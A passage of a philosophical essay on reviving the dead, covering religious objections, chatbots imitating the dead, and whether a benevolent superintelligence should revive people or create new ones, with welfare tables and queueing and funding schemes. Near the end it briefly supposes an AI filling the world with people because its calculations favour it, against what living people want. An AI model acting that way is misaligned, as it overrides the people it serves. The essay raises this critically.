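Goldfeder's distinction seems right, and Christians have a similar one. Jesus raised Lazarus to ordinary life, in which he would presumably die again, whereas believers expect the final resurrection to end death for good. Revivers would be returning Agnes to the kind of life Lazarus returned to. God could still resurrect her after her second death, so they wouldn't have taken over his task, but they might still lack his permission. In one passage of the Talmud, God entrusts the key of resurrection to no messenger, and in another he lends it to Elijah. Halperin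 could say that Elijah had asked for the key, and that revivers can't show that God has given it to them too.

Catholic theologians make a similar argument in the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), published with the approval of Pope Leo XIV. They write of God, "Only He can decide who is born and who dies". They are arguing against transhumanism in general, and they call its search for immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant". Taken literally, their sentence about God would also forbid doctors to restart a stopped heart, which Catholic hospitals do routinely. A Catholic who opposes revival therefore has to explain how it differs from resuscitation.

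The same theologians insist that history can't be fulfilled without justice for its victims. They look to God and eternal life for that justice. Horkheimer thought anyone who denied that the slain were really slain would have to look there too.

Villegas (2023), in *The desire to upload*, concludes that the underlying disagreement between Christian theology and transhumanism is about how far God intervenes in history. Cannon and Berger both expect a resurrection but disagree on the same question. If God works through people, waiting for him to act alone looks like disobedience, but if he will raise the dead himself at a time of his choosing, trying to do it first looks like presumption.

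### Can revivers rebuild a soul?

A Catholic could say that revival differs from resuscitation because Agnes's soul has gone. The International Theological Commission holds that an immortal soul organises matter into a living body, and worries about people treating self-awareness as information they could move to a digital medium. If the Commission is right, letters and DNA might show revivers what Agnes was like but wouldn't let them bring back her soul.

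Cannon replies that revival requires only a correlation between body and mind. The body needn't create the mind, and perhaps it channels one that comes from somewhere else. On that view, revivers who built the right body might get Agnes's mind back. But identical twins have very similar bodies and, according to Catholics, separate souls, so a closely matching body wouldn't guarantee the right soul.

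Catholics also believe that God creates each human soul directly. If a woman with Agnes's memories woke up in a human body, a Catholic might think that God had returned Agnes's soul or that he had given the woman a new one. Some people might conclude that she had no soul and use this as an excuse to mistreat her. But the Church, which opposes in vitro fertilisation, holds that children conceived this way have the same dignity as any others. Someone who thinks the revivers were wrong to wake Agnes can likewise insist that they treat her well.

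Halperin's objection applies most strongly to a digital revival. He thinks the soul belongs to mind and body together, and that people exist to serve God by keeping the commandments. A digital person could pray, but couldn't keep commandments that require a body, such as eating unleavened bread at Passover.

Buddhists generally deny that there is a permanent soul, and traditionally hold that a stream of consciousness continues from one life into another. Suppose Tashi, a Tibetan farmer, died in 1750. According to his own beliefs, he has since been reborn, perhaps several times, and someone alive today may be his continuation. On this view, anyone who rebuilt Tashi would create a man with his memories while his stream of consciousness continued elsewhere.

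### The ban on consulting the dead

The book of Deuteronomy forbids people to consult ghosts or seek oracles from the dead. Protestant writers have applied this ban to AI imitations of the dead, including in the Christian Research Institute's *Resurrecting the Dead with AI?* A writer for The Gospel Coalition calls the use of these chatbots "technological necromancy" and thinks it draws Christians away from their hope in the gospel. An essayist in The Forward, a Jewish publication, doubts that the ban is a compelling answer to digital duplicates of the dead.

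It is reasonable to doubt that the biblical ban on necromancy covers a program that imitates a dead man, since the program doesn't contact him. In *The Speech of the Dead*, published in The New Atlantis, Daniel Walden gives a reason it might. In the first book of Samuel, King Saul disguises himself and asks a medium at Endor to summon the dead prophet Samuel, and she cries out when Samuel appears. Walden suggests that she was a fraud who hadn't expected anybody to come, and that the ban is aimed at deception as much as at magic, because grief makes people easy to manipulate.

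Walden applies this to a 2020 political advertisement. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager murdered in the Parkland school shooting, used AI to show him asking viewers to vote on his behalf. Walden accepts that they had the legal right to use his likeness. He objects that the advertisement makes viewers feel Joaquin is present and has a stake in the election, when the fight against gun violence now belongs to the living.

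If the ban is about deception, it is a good objection to imitations but a weak one to real revival, since a Joaquin who had really come back could speak for himself. But the story also bears on real revival, because Samuel asks Saul why he has disturbed him. Saul was frightened and wanted advice, and he brought Samuel back without considering whether Samuel wanted to come.

Deception also matters in *Creating an AI-generated video of a deceased person*, a fatwa (religious ruling) from Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official body for issuing fatwas. A programmer had asked whether he could make a video of a client's late father. Dar al-Ifta allows this if the video reflects the father's usual speech and movements and is meant to comfort people or prompt prayers for him. It forbids making him say things he never said, take on commitments he never made or testify to something he didn't witness. This would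 probably rule out the avatar of Christopher Pelkey, which spoke lines his sister wrote, and most chatbots of the dead that compose new sentences.

The fatwa doesn't address real revival. In the Qur'an, Jesus gives life to the dead with God's permission, but there is also a barrier behind the dead until the day God raises them. A Muslim might infer that revival is impossible, or possible only if God allows it. Even then, a successful revival wouldn't prove that God approved of it, because Muslims believe that he also allows murders.

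### Accepting a death

In November 2026, as Filipinos were remembering their dead, Cardinal Pablo Virgilio David criticised American funeral companies that offer an "AI Afterlife". *AI 'resurrections' test grief's limits* (Damicog, 2026) reports that he asked whether people were preserving a memory or "creating an illusion that they have never really died". He said an avatar is a machine generating responses from data. Green, an expert quoted in the Trenton Monitor's *AI 'resurrections' raise ethical issues, prolong grief, say Catholic experts*, calls the phrase "digital resurrection" a mockery of the word "resurrection" but would accept a "digital scrapbook". Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta forbids even an accurate video of a dead parent if a son wants it in order to reject reality, renew his grief or inwardly object to God's law on death.

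Elaine Lai, a scholar of Buddhism writing for Religion News Service, warns that a chatbot may strengthen a mourner's attachment to an illusion. In the Great Perfection, the Tibetan tradition she studies, grief is a chance to gain insight. The nineteenth-century teacher Patrul Rinpoche advised people neither to indulge their thoughts nor to reject them, and a chatbot that answers whenever a mourner wants it to makes indulging them easy.

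These warnings are all about imitations. An older Buddhist story comes closer to real revival. Kisa Gotami carries her dead son from house to house asking for medicine, until the Buddha tells her to bring him a mustard seed from a home where nobody has died. She can't find such a home, and comes to accept that death is universal.

The Buddha's lesson would still be true if there were a medicine for the boy, because he would die eventually. But a mother can accept that everyone dies and still have her son treated. The argument from acceptance is also about mourners, and Agnes no longer has any. It gives a widow a reason not to spend her life waiting for her husband's return, but it doesn't show that reviving him would be wrong.

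### Would ancestors want to come back?

Revival could conflict with the purpose of Japanese ancestor rites, which is to help the dead move on. According to Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, memorial services help a dead person mature in stages into an ancestor who lives in the Pure Land, a Buddhist paradise. Reviving a grandfather would bring him back from the place his family had spent years helping him to reach. They would also have to decide whether to go on making offerings to him once he was alive again.

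Confucian duties to parents, like Fedorov's debt, continue after death. But in the *Book of Rites*, Confucius warns against treating the dead as completely dead, which would be unloving, or as completely alive, which would be unwise. He therefore approves of burying them with objects that nobody could use, such as lutes that are strung but not in tune. A daughter who consults a chatbot as though her dead father were listening is probably treating him too much like a living person. If he really came back, the warning would no longer apply, and she would have the same duties to him as before he died. Those duties don't tell her whether to bring him back, though a dutiful daughter would presumably want to know what he wished.

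### What would revivers owe a believer?

Revivers shouldn't stage a heaven for Agnes, but they also shouldn't tell her that heaven doesn't exist. She will remember nothing between her death in 1380 and her waking, because the revivers built her from traces of her earthly life. She would have no memories of heaven even if Agnes had spent six centuries there. The revivers should explain this to her, because she might otherwise conclude that there was nothing to remember and lose her faith.

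They would also owe her access to a priest who doesn't work for them. The priest would face the identity problem immediately, because the Church baptises a person only once. If the woman is Agnes, she was baptised as a baby, and if she is somebody new, she has never been baptised. Catholic priests already use conditional baptism for such doubts, in which the priest says he baptises the person only if they are not already baptised. She could then take part in church life without anyone having to decide whether she is Agnes.

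A believer who expected judgment might have a more serious complaint. Suppose Agnes confessed on her deathbed and died sure that God had forgiven her. In her second life she could sin again, and she might fear losing the salvation she thought was safe. Other believers would be grateful for the extra time. In the Qur'an, a dying man begs God to send him back to do the good he neglected, and God refuses.

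Tashi may want to know whether somebody else is now living his next life. The revivers can't tell him, and should admit that. They can offer him teachers and time to practise. He may value these more than anything else about the new world, since Tibetan Buddhists regard a human life as a rare opportunity to work towards enlightenment.

### Is faith an implied refusal?

No religious authority seems to have argued that a dead person's faith amounts to a refusal of revival. A woman's hope to be with God for ever may suggest that she wouldn't have wanted to be revived, but Christians with that hope still call ambulances, and doctors don't take a crucifix around a patient's neck as an instruction to let her die. Doctors look for a more specific refusal. In 1990 an Ontario appeals court upheld damages of $20,000 against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness carrying a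 signed card that refused it.

Revival after six centuries differs from an ambulance call, however, because a Christian who accepts treatment expects to reach heaven later, whereas Agnes might think the revivers had taken her out of it. If heaven exists and she is there, they will either fail to reach her and create somebody else, or bring her back from perfect happiness. If it doesn't exist, they will give her a life in place of nothing. Enoch's example of the Christian Scientist suggests that people can have a duty to respect a commitment even if they think it rests on a mistake, so revivers who aren't religious may still have to consider the possibility that she is in heaven.

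Counting all faith as refusal would also go too far. Nearly everyone who died before 1800 belonged to some religion, so revivers could bring back hardly anyone from before then. They would have to exclude people who went to church because their neighbours did, and people who died terrified of hell and badly wanted another ten years. Believing in resurrection doesn't amount to consent either, since Agnes expected God to raise her and had never heard of the revivers.

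It would be better to treat faith as evidence of what a particular person wanted, and to give it more weight the more clearly it bears on coming back to life. For an ordinary villager like Agnes, faith is a reason to hesitate. Teresa of Ávila, the sixteenth-century Spanish nun, wrote in a poem that she was so impatient to be with God that she was dying because she did not die. She never refused revival, but her poem comes close to a refusal. She also left several books and hundreds of letters, so revivers looking for rich traces might be especially tempted to start with her.

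## Should a benevolent superintelligence revive the dead or create new people?

Suppose a benevolent superintelligence can revive anyone who left rich enough traces, and can also create new people. It has 300 units of resources. Creating a person takes 1 unit and gives her a life with a well-being of 100. Reviving a person takes 1.5 units, because the AI has to reconstruct her past and then help her adjust, and her second life has a well-being of 90. With these invented numbers, the AI can create 300 people with a total well-being of 30,000, or revive 200 people with a total of 18,000.

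Turchin restates an objection he has often met, that re-running the past would add suffering and use up resources. It would also produce badly adapted people, and rehabilitating them by changing most of their traits would take still more resources. On this view, new people could be healthy and at home in their world from the start. A commenter on *Resurrection through simulation* suggested creating new kinds of people who wouldn't need to suffer at all.

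People who raise the objection tend to overlook how much new people would need. A baby needs about twenty years of care. The AI could skip childhood by creating adults, but they would have either no past or an invented one, and a woman with an invented past might need as much help as Agnes. Still, nobody would have to tell a new child that everyone she loved died centuries ago, so revived people would probably need more help.

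### What the main views imply

The table shows how much good one unit of resources does on each view, using the resource requirements above. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| View | New person | Revived original | Revived person who is really someone new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Average view, if the average life so far is worth 50 | 50 | 60 | 27 |
| Average view, if the average life so far is worth 20 | 80 | 60 | 47 |
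| Priority to the worse off, if the original's first life was worth 50 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Person-affecting view | 0 | 60 | 0 |

On the total view, creating new people is better, whether or not a revived woman is the original. Mourners' happiness also counts, so the two options would be equally good if each revival also gave the family 60 units of well-being. That might be true of a young mother who died last year, but not of Agnes, because nobody is waiting for her.

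On the average view, an outcome is better if the average well-being per life is higher. Reviving an original adds 90 units to a life that is already in the count, so all 90 go toward raising the average. A new life contributes only the amount by which its well-being exceeds the existing average. (Dividing the figures in those two rows by the number of lives gives the change in the average.) Revival is therefore better here if the average life so far is worth more than 40.

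That average depends on whose lives are counted. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that several views which don't simply add up well-being behave almost like views that do, once there is a large enough background population that our choices don't affect. Wild animals born in the next century, including perhaps 10 trillion mammals, could be such a population. Most wild animals die young. If their lives count and their average well-being is close to zero, the average view favours new people almost as strongly as the total view does. Counting only the lives the AI can affect would avoid this result, but the paper argues that it gives up the aim of making the world better from an impartial point of view.

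A view that gives priority to the worse off does not clearly favour reviving the dead, even though so many of them had short, hard lives. One way to model such a view is to take the square root of each person's lifetime well-being before adding. A new person then goes from 0 to 10. A woman whose first life was worth 50 goes from about 7.1 to 11.8, a gain of 4.8, or 3.2 per unit of cost. The new person gains more because she starts at zero. A baby who died with no well-being also starts at zero, and only people whose first lives were worse than nothing start lower. The priority view clearly favours revival only if it ignores the benefit of being created, which makes it a person-affecting view.

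On the usual person-affecting view, creating a happy person does no good in itself, because nobody would have been worse off without it. Revival can benefit the dead, provided that it brings back the original person. The drawback of this view is that it gives the AI no reason to prefer a future full of happy new people to an empty one.

The choice of view also affects how soon people should build a superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers this question only for people who already exist. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Including the dead could change that result. An eighty-year-old may die during a delay, but the dead lose nothing by waiting while their traces last, and a catastrophe that destroyed the archives would end their only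 chance of revival. If revival were possible, the eighty-year-old might also have less to fear from waiting.

### What kind of people are the dead?

In the discussion under Cannell's post, one commenter denied that the dead have any claim to priority over new people. The commenter argued that the choice is between two kinds of new mind, one modelled on a mind that once existed and one built to a better design. On this view, neither mind exists in our part of the universe at the time of the choice, although the information to build either one does. An opponent replied that the first mind does exist, in the universe's past, while the newly designed one does not.

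The dispute about existence seems less important than whether anyone who has already lived would benefit. If the reconstructed woman is Agnes, the AI is continuing her life, so the commenter's description is wrong. If she is somebody new, the description is right, and resembling a dead weaver gives her no better claim to be created than any other possible person has.

The dead are therefore best treated as a third group, distinct from both living and possible people. They had plans, attachments and something to lose, as living people do, but they have no present needs and do not suffer while the AI decides. Failing to create a possible person leaves no one with even a disputed complaint, whereas a woman who died at thirty lost decades she wanted.

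Singer (2012) gives a related reason for preferring fewer people with longer lives: "only those who are born know what death deprives them of". This fits an adult who died wanting more time better than it fits Agnes's daughter, since a child of three has little idea what death is. But losing a future can be bad even for someone who never understood that she would lose it, so the claim would be better based on the loss than on knowing about it.

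### Longer lives or more lives?

Philosophers have debated a similar choice between extending the lives of living people and creating new people. Gizmodo's *Would living forever make us happier* describes a drug, imagined by Singer, that slows ageing from middle age and extends the average life from about 75 years to about 150, without restoring youthful health. If the Earth can support only so many people, longer lives leave room for fewer births. Singer concluded that people shouldn't develop the drug, because the extra years would be less happy than the years new people would have had, and so there would be less happiness overall.

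The philosopher Russell Blackford rejected this test in an excerpt published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2009). He argues that we want "whatever actual lives come into being" to go well, rather than wanting the largest possible sum of happiness, and that a benevolent decision-maker may therefore choose differently from one who is maximising a total. On his account, a superintelligence that always picked the 300 new people would be maximising happiness but wouldn't be especially benevolent.

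But benevolence doesn't settle the matter in favour of the dead. If the AI created the 300, their lives would also be actual, and would go very well. Under Blackford's test, the AI should treat whoever comes into being kindly and help people who are already here. The test supports revival only if the dead are among the people a benevolent agent would want to help.

Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, accepts Singer's test but disputes his factual assumptions. He cites research finding that people are on average happiest in their later years, and he expects happy people to be the keenest to live longer. If happy people were also the keenest to be revived, and the AI brought back only people who had asked for it, their second lives might be worth more than 90. The research on later years is less helpful for revival, because people who grow old happily usually do so among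 friends they have known for years.

### Grandparents, strangers and patients

Cannell defends revival by describing how people already value one another. Most people care most about themselves, then about family, people they have known, their tribe and people vaguely like them, with concern declining as others become less similar or less closely related. If future people have the same attitudes, they will value a recreated grandmother above a villager roughly based on history, and the villager above a person with no link to the past. Cannell concludes that this extra value can outweigh the suffering involved in recreating a real life. He adds that many other historical people may be recreated along with those who are valued most.

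Giving more weight to people who are closer to the revivers may not favour most of the dead. In 2400, a new person who shared the revivers' language, tastes and beliefs would resemble them far more than Agnes, a weaver from 1380, would. Agnes would matter more to them than the new person only if they cared about descent or history for its own sake, and some wouldn't.

Partiality is also a poor basis for public policy. A daughter may save her own mother from a fire before a stranger, but an official who allocates kidneys may not move his mother to the top of the list. A superintelligence deciding who will live is more like the official. Cannell's list of things people care about includes tribe, which has often been an excuse for treating outsiders badly. His account may predict whom people would revive, but it doesn't show that they would be right.

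A defender of revival in the thread was unmoved by this sort of worry. They preferred an afterlife with grandparents to one full of "better designs", and asked whose standard made the designs better. The question is fair, because a mind that never suffers is better in one respect but may be worse in others. Another participant would rather create a child who studies nature through many hardships than one who spends life in passive bliss. But that preference doesn't yet favour reviving the dead, since a new person could study nature too.

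Another argument in the thread appeals to self-interest. People who make minds will want rescuing the dead to be the right choice, so that later people will rescue them. The argument works only if later people follow their example, and anyone who already expects to live indefinitely has little need for such a rescue.

Turchin's comparison with the sick is stronger. No hospital refuses to treat a dying man because the money would pay for the creation of several healthy babies. When hospitals ration care, they compare patients with other patients. Ordinary medicine thus gives almost no weight to people who might be created instead, which fits the person-affecting view much better than the total view.

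A supporter of the total view can answer that abandoning patients would make everyone else afraid of falling ill, a reason that doesn't apply to Agnes because a policy on revival can't frighten her. But fear isn't the only reason to treat the dying man, since doctors would owe him care even if he had no family and nobody would ever hear what happened to him. The comparison gives the AI a reason to help Agnes before it considers creating new people, but only if the reconstructed woman would be Agnes and helping her wouldn't require an unreasonable sacrifice.

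### Would replacing people also excuse killing them?

If a new happy life fully makes up for leaving Agnes dead, it may also make up for killing someone. Suppose Maria is alive and can expect another 60 units of well-being. An AI that killed her painlessly and created a new person with a life worth 100 would increase the total by 40, minus any well-being lost in the process. One critic in the thread thinks such consequences show that the total view is badly wrong.

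Someone more sympathetic to the total view replied there that people live with far less stress if society strongly protects their lives. That is a good reason to forbid the practice, but it doesn't explain why killing Maria secretly is wrong. It also treats the wrong as a matter of other people's anxiety, although most of the wrong was done to her.

Singer tried to explain why persons, unlike animals without self-awareness, can't be replaced in this way. McMahan (2025) examines Singer's main argument, the "debit view of preferences", in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* On this view, an unsatisfied preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only clears the debt. A new person brings new debts and can at best clear them, so creating her can't make up for the debts Maria leaves behind. The debit view would strongly favour reviving the dead over creating new people, because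 a woman who died at thirty left plans that she could complete in a second life.

McMahan argues that the debit view is untenable. One difficulty is that it implies every birth makes the world worse, since nobody gets everything they want. Singer's position would also give no reason to revive people who died as newborns rather than create new people, because newborns aren't yet self-aware and so would count as replaceable.

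A simpler explanation is that killing Maria takes away a life she has a right to keep, while choosing new people over Agnes takes nothing she still has. An AI could therefore always refuse to kill and replace anyone, and still spend its 300 units on new people. The worry about killing is a serious objection to relying on the total view alone, but it doesn't show that the dead should come first.

### Tipler's loving intelligence

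The physicist Frank Tipler thought a sufficiently advanced intelligence would revive everyone. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), he supposes that life will spread through the universe, which will eventually collapse and give life unlimited computing power before the end. He calls the final state the Omega Point and regards it as a person. He expects it to want to know everything about the past, and he thinks a perfect simulation of a dead person would be that person, alive again.

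In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler adds an argument from game theory, the study of how agents should act when each one's results depend on what the others do.

1. People in the far future will be immortal, or will expect resurrection, and will deal with one another an infinite number of times.
2. In those conditions it pays to treat others well unless they have just treated you badly.
3. The easiest way to follow that policy is to be kind to everybody whenever kindness is cheap.
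4. Resurrecting humanity and keeping it alive would take only a tiny share of the available computing power.
5. The people of the far future will therefore probably do it.

Tipler borrows a definition of love from the economist Gary Becker, under which one person loves another if she treats the other's welfare as an end in itself and is happier when the other is happier. In an argument he calls "nonrigorous", Tipler concludes that people will live again because the Omega Point loves them.

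The argument has a gap between its third step and its fifth. Cooperation is beneficial when the other side can return a favour or punish a betrayal, and Tipler admits that resurrected people could do neither. A superintelligence could easily tell its partners from its dependants and be kind only to its partners. Cooperation also doesn't always last, since in some simulations generous strategies spread until exploiters can prosper among them. Kindness adopted out of self-interest isn't love by Becker's definition, which requires caring about the other person's welfare for its own sake.

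*Colonising the Galaxies*, a philosopher's 1999 critique of Tipler, finds it hard to see why the owners of such computers would choose to emulate people who had actually lived. It also notes that the universe seemed likely to keep expanding, in which case no collapse would supply the computing power.

Even if a superintelligence really loved people, that wouldn't decide whether it should revive Agnes or create someone new. Parents sometimes love a child before conceiving one, and a superintelligence could feel the same about people it was planning to create. Tipler avoids the choice by doing both. He thought that if the records were too poor, the Omega Point could simulate every possible human being. He acknowledged that this would also "resurrect" people who had never lived, but replied that they had lived in other branches of reality. He estimated that the number of people human DNA could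 specify is 1 followed by a million zeros, so an AI with limited resources would still have to choose.

### How much more would the dead have to count?

Instead of adopting one view, the AI could give extra weight to the well-being of people who have already lived. In the opening example, a new life yields 100 per unit of cost and a revived life yields 60. If *w* is the weight on a revived person's well-being, revival wins when

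60 × *w* > 100

which means that *w* must exceed about 1.67.

The extra weight makes sense only if the revived person is the original. Suppose the original's well-being counts triple and that of a new person with her memories counts once. If *p* is the chance that the revived person is the original, the average weight is 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and revival is the better choice when *p* is more than one third. This result is sensitive to the inputs.

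| Change to the example | Revived well-being per unit of cost | Weight needed | Chance of identity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1.67 | 33% |
| Revival costs 1.1 | 82 | 1.22 | 11% |
| Revival costs 3 | 30 | 3.33 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| The second life is worth 60 | 40 | 2.5 | 75% |
| The original counts double | 60 | 1.67 | 67% |
| The original counts five times | 60 | 1.67 | 17% |

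The example also assumes that a revived person is equally happy whether or not she is the original. If a new person were troubled by her borrowed memories and had a life worth only 60, the chance that revival brings back the original would have to exceed 43%.

Uncertainty between moral views can produce a weight like 3. On the person-affecting view, the original's well-being counts in full and a new person's doesn't count. On the total view, both count in full. Someone who gives each view a probability of one half and averages the results in effect gives the original twice the weight of a new person. If they instead give the person-affecting view a probability of two thirds, the original gets three times the weight.

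Cannell would object that identity comes in degrees. He thinks creating a "somewhat historical person" is already worth something, and that a closer match is worth more. The weight could then rise steadily with resemblance. But close resemblance is not partial survival, as identical twins show, and people who think Agnes either comes back or doesn't will want to know the chance that she does. That chance is surely far below a third if the only traces are a court roll and some bones.

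### What "benevolent" leaves open

The word "benevolent" leaves open whose good the AI is trying to serve and whose idea of the good it accepts. The defender of revival who wanted grandparents in the afterlife also wrote that a friendly AI would help, "by its definition". But other people would want different things from it. A couple might want its help raising ten children, and a third person might want neither new people nor revived ones. If it followed the wishes of everyone alive, the dead with devoted relatives would return, but those with none might not. If it also followed the wishes of the dead, it would have to leave Martin alone and would know almost nothing about what Agnes wanted.

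Abundant resources would reduce the conflict between reviving the dead and creating new people. According to *The Physics of Immortality*, a London Review of Books review of Tipler's book, a computer weighing 100 grams may one day simulate 10,000 thinking people. At that rate, simulating all 109 billion dead in PRB's estimate would take about 1,100 tonnes of machinery, roughly the weight of three loaded jumbo jets. Reconstructing them would take more resources, but running the simulations might take relatively few.

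Having vast resources wouldn't remove the conflict between reviving the dead and creating new people, because the AI could always use the same resources to run new people. Suppose it could support a million billion new lives. Given the resource requirements in the example, reviving all the dead would use less than 0.02% of its resources. On the total view, it would also mean giving up as much well-being as 65 billion happy new lives contain. Whether that loss is trivial or enormous depends on whether anyone should mind that possible people never exist.

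Either choice would also change the world for people already alive. The 109 billion dead would outnumber the 8 billion living by more than thirteen to one, and the AI could create new people in even greater numbers. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's preferences, as if a planner could decide when to operate. The critic adds that people may want happy lives for their children, or a world they can understand. The same complaint applies to an AI that fills the world with people because its calculations favor doing so.

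A benevolent superintelligence should need a public decision before reviving or creating people on a large scale, especially since it couldn't reverse a mistake without killing them. A vote wouldn't be perfectly fair, because neither the dead nor possible people could take part, and the majority might choose to create people like themselves. A vote also shouldn't cancel what a state owes to someone it killed. A long debate wouldn't deprive possible people of anything, but some of the dead could lose their only chance of returning if the letters needed to revive them rotted in the meantime. The AI could reasonably preserve those letters before anyone had decided what to do with them.

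## Who should be revived first?

Even if the public voted to revive the dead, the dead couldn't all come back at once, because each would need computing power, a home and help adjusting. At 10,000 revivals a year, reviving 100 billion people would take ten million years. Finishing within a thousand years would require 100 million revivals a year.

Meanwhile, more people would die. PRB's population figures imply about 59 million deaths a year between 2010 and 2022. At that rate, 10,000 revivals a year would offset about an hour and a half of the world's deaths, and clearing the backlog in a thousand years would take nearly 160 million revivals a year. A society that can rebuild minds may also have learned to prevent most deaths, but it would still have the backlog of people who died earlier.

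People placed late in the queue could also miss being revived at all. Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that war, poverty or a decision to stop ends the programme for good. A person due in a thousand years has about a 90% chance of being revived, while a person due in 100,000 years has about 1 chance in 23,000. A resurrection simulation would reconstruct most people together, but the revivers would still have to decide whom to wake first.

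### Whose traces survive

Revivers would find it easiest to start with the people who left the most traces, which favours those who lived after the invention of photography and sound recording. In the mid-1700s, only about three in five English men and two in five English women could sign a marriage register. Rich families had attics to keep letters in, while poor people often appear in official records only because they were in trouble, as Agnes does. The American censuses of 1850 and 1860 listed most enslaved people by age, sex and colour under their owner's name, without giving their own names. Anyone trying to reconstruct one of them might have to rely on the owner's letters.

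Better software may not remove the bias. Peng, Gui and colleagues ran new tests on the digital twins built from more than 500 answers per person (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). The twins predicted new answers more accurately for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views, although everyone had answered the same kinds of questions. Overall, the twins were hardly more accurate than models given only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age and income.

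Di Cursi and colleagues found that a model's answers can drift towards the average. If revivers ranked the dead by how well a model predicted their recorded behaviour, they might therefore put the most ordinary people first without reconstructing any of them accurately. A superintelligence might do much better, but its makers would need to check that it did.

### Whom each rule favours

| Who goes first | Whom this favours | Who waits longest |
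|---|---|---|
| People with the best-preserved traces | Diarists, officials, people who lived online | Young children, people who couldn't write |
| The most recent dead | People whose families are still alive | People who died long ago |
| People whose descendants pay | Ancestors of the rich | The childless, families that were wiped out |
| People who paid in advance | Rich people who had heard of revival | Everyone who died before anyone sold it |
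| People the state selects | National heroes | The state's opponents |
| People with the shortest or worst lives | Infants, victims of hunger and disease | People who died old and content |
| Victims of genocide and slavery | People who suffered the gravest injustices | People whose deaths were nobody's fault |
| The most useful | Scientists, entertainers, speakers of lost languages | People with ordinary skills |
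| Winners of a lottery | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |

A drawback of reviving the most recent dead first is that, if people die faster than they can be revived, revivers will never reach anyone who died before the programme began.

Reviving the people with the shortest lives first would mean starting with newborns. According to Our World in Data, 40% of children in mid-18th-century Sweden died before they were 15, and about half did in Bavaria. If 40% of the 109 billion dead estimated by PRB died as children, revivers waking 100 million people a year would need more than 400 years before they got to any adults. Someone would also have to raise these children, most of whom left almost no traces.

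A lottery treats everyone alike, but about half the winners would have been born before the year 1, and revivers would know almost nothing about them.

### Lessons from organ transplants

Doctors already have to decide whom to treat first. More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Transplant waiting list*. The OPTN, the network that sets the American rules, considers how long patients have waited for a kidney. It offers the longest-lasting kidneys first to the patients likely to need them longest, and gives extra priority to children and patients who are hard to match.

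Just as hard-to-match patients can get priority, people with thin records could get extra archive work from revivers instead of automatically going to the back of the queue.

The American Medical Association (AMA)'s *Allocating limited health care resources* rules out choosing patients by social worth, which counts against reviving the most useful people first. An older AMA statement, *Opinion 2.03*, also ruled out choosing by ability to pay, but allowed "first come, first served" between patients with similar needs. The AMA's newer *Crisis standards of care* prefers a lottery in such cases, because wealthier people can get to a doctor sooner. Rich families could likewise be the first to apply for a revival.

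Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) think a lottery isn't enough by itself, because it gives a person who has lived only twenty years the same chance as one who has lived far longer. But they note that a lottery is simple and hard to corrupt, and suggest combining it with other principles. It seems right to use a lottery this way in revival too, once revivers have excluded people who refused and people they can't reconstruct.

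### Who would pay?

An essay published online in 2026 compares revival with organ transplantation in the 1970s, when treatment was very scarce. According to the essay, letting families pay would probably favour people with rich descendants, and having the state pay would probably produce an official list of approved ancestors. People who paid in advance would at least have consented to their own revival, but only the wealthy could afford to do so. The essay therefore proposes several layers of funding.

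- Families pay for their own ancestors, with insurance to spread the cost.
- States and charities pay for people whose families died out or aren't interested.
- Companies may sponsor people who are likely to earn money, under strict labour protections.
- Public money builds the machines, which operate under regulation, and non-commercial bodies look after people once they wake.

According to the essay, families must provide most of the money because no state programme could revive billions of people. But the price matters more than who pays it. At $2 million each, the invented price of Agnes's revival, reviving 10,000 people a year would cost $20 billion, which a large state could afford. Reviving 100 million people a year would cost $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, so families couldn't afford it either.

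Families may also stop paying. The first cryonics organisations relied on relatives to pay for refrigeration. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* reports that grieving families generally paid for a year or two and then stopped. When the Cryonics Society of California ran out of money, all its frozen clients thawed except James Bedford, the first person it had preserved. A single payment for a revival is easier to meet than an endless bill, but Agnes's descendants, unlike those relatives, never knew the person they would be paying for.

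Family payment would also make a person's return depend on having relatives who care. OPTN's *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* rejects a similar condition for transplants. It says patients shouldn't have to prove they have social support, and warns that such requirements can worsen existing inequalities.

People who pay in advance don't have to rely on their relatives' generosity, but they may still have to rely on their honesty. The blog Fight Aging!, which supports cryonics, claims that families have repeatedly sabotaged a relative's arrangements to get the life insurance money.

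The proposal also conflicts with the essay's own consent rule, which allows revival only for people who left written agreement. The essay accepts that this excludes almost everyone in history. Families would then have hardly any ancestors to pay for, and the state hardly any victims of past genocides to help. The layers make more sense for people who die from now on and can leave instructions.

A fairer programme could begin while people are alive. In *Cryonics for all?* (2020), the philosopher Tena Thau asks whether governments should fund, encourage or even require cryonics, instead of leaving it to people who can afford it. She bases her case for such policies on a general principle of beneficence, or doing good to others. She thinks objections about cost and population can be answered, but sees a more serious objection in the risk that revivers would make people suffer.

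Her argument, applied to traces, would support a free public archive where a cleaner could leave as full a record as a banker. Recording interviews would probably cost much less than freezing bodies. Compulsory deposits would be harder to defend, since Martin, who refused revival, may want his papers destroyed. An archive would help people who are already dead only by preserving what they left.

### Are some minds easier to recover?

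The 2026 essay also predicts that writers, mystics and dissenters would be easier to reconstruct accurately than politicians or chief executives, whose words mostly repeat those of their institutions. It claims that chronic poverty makes minds less coherent and therefore harder to recover. These claims are speculative, and the essay describes most of its contents as "preformal" and opinionated.

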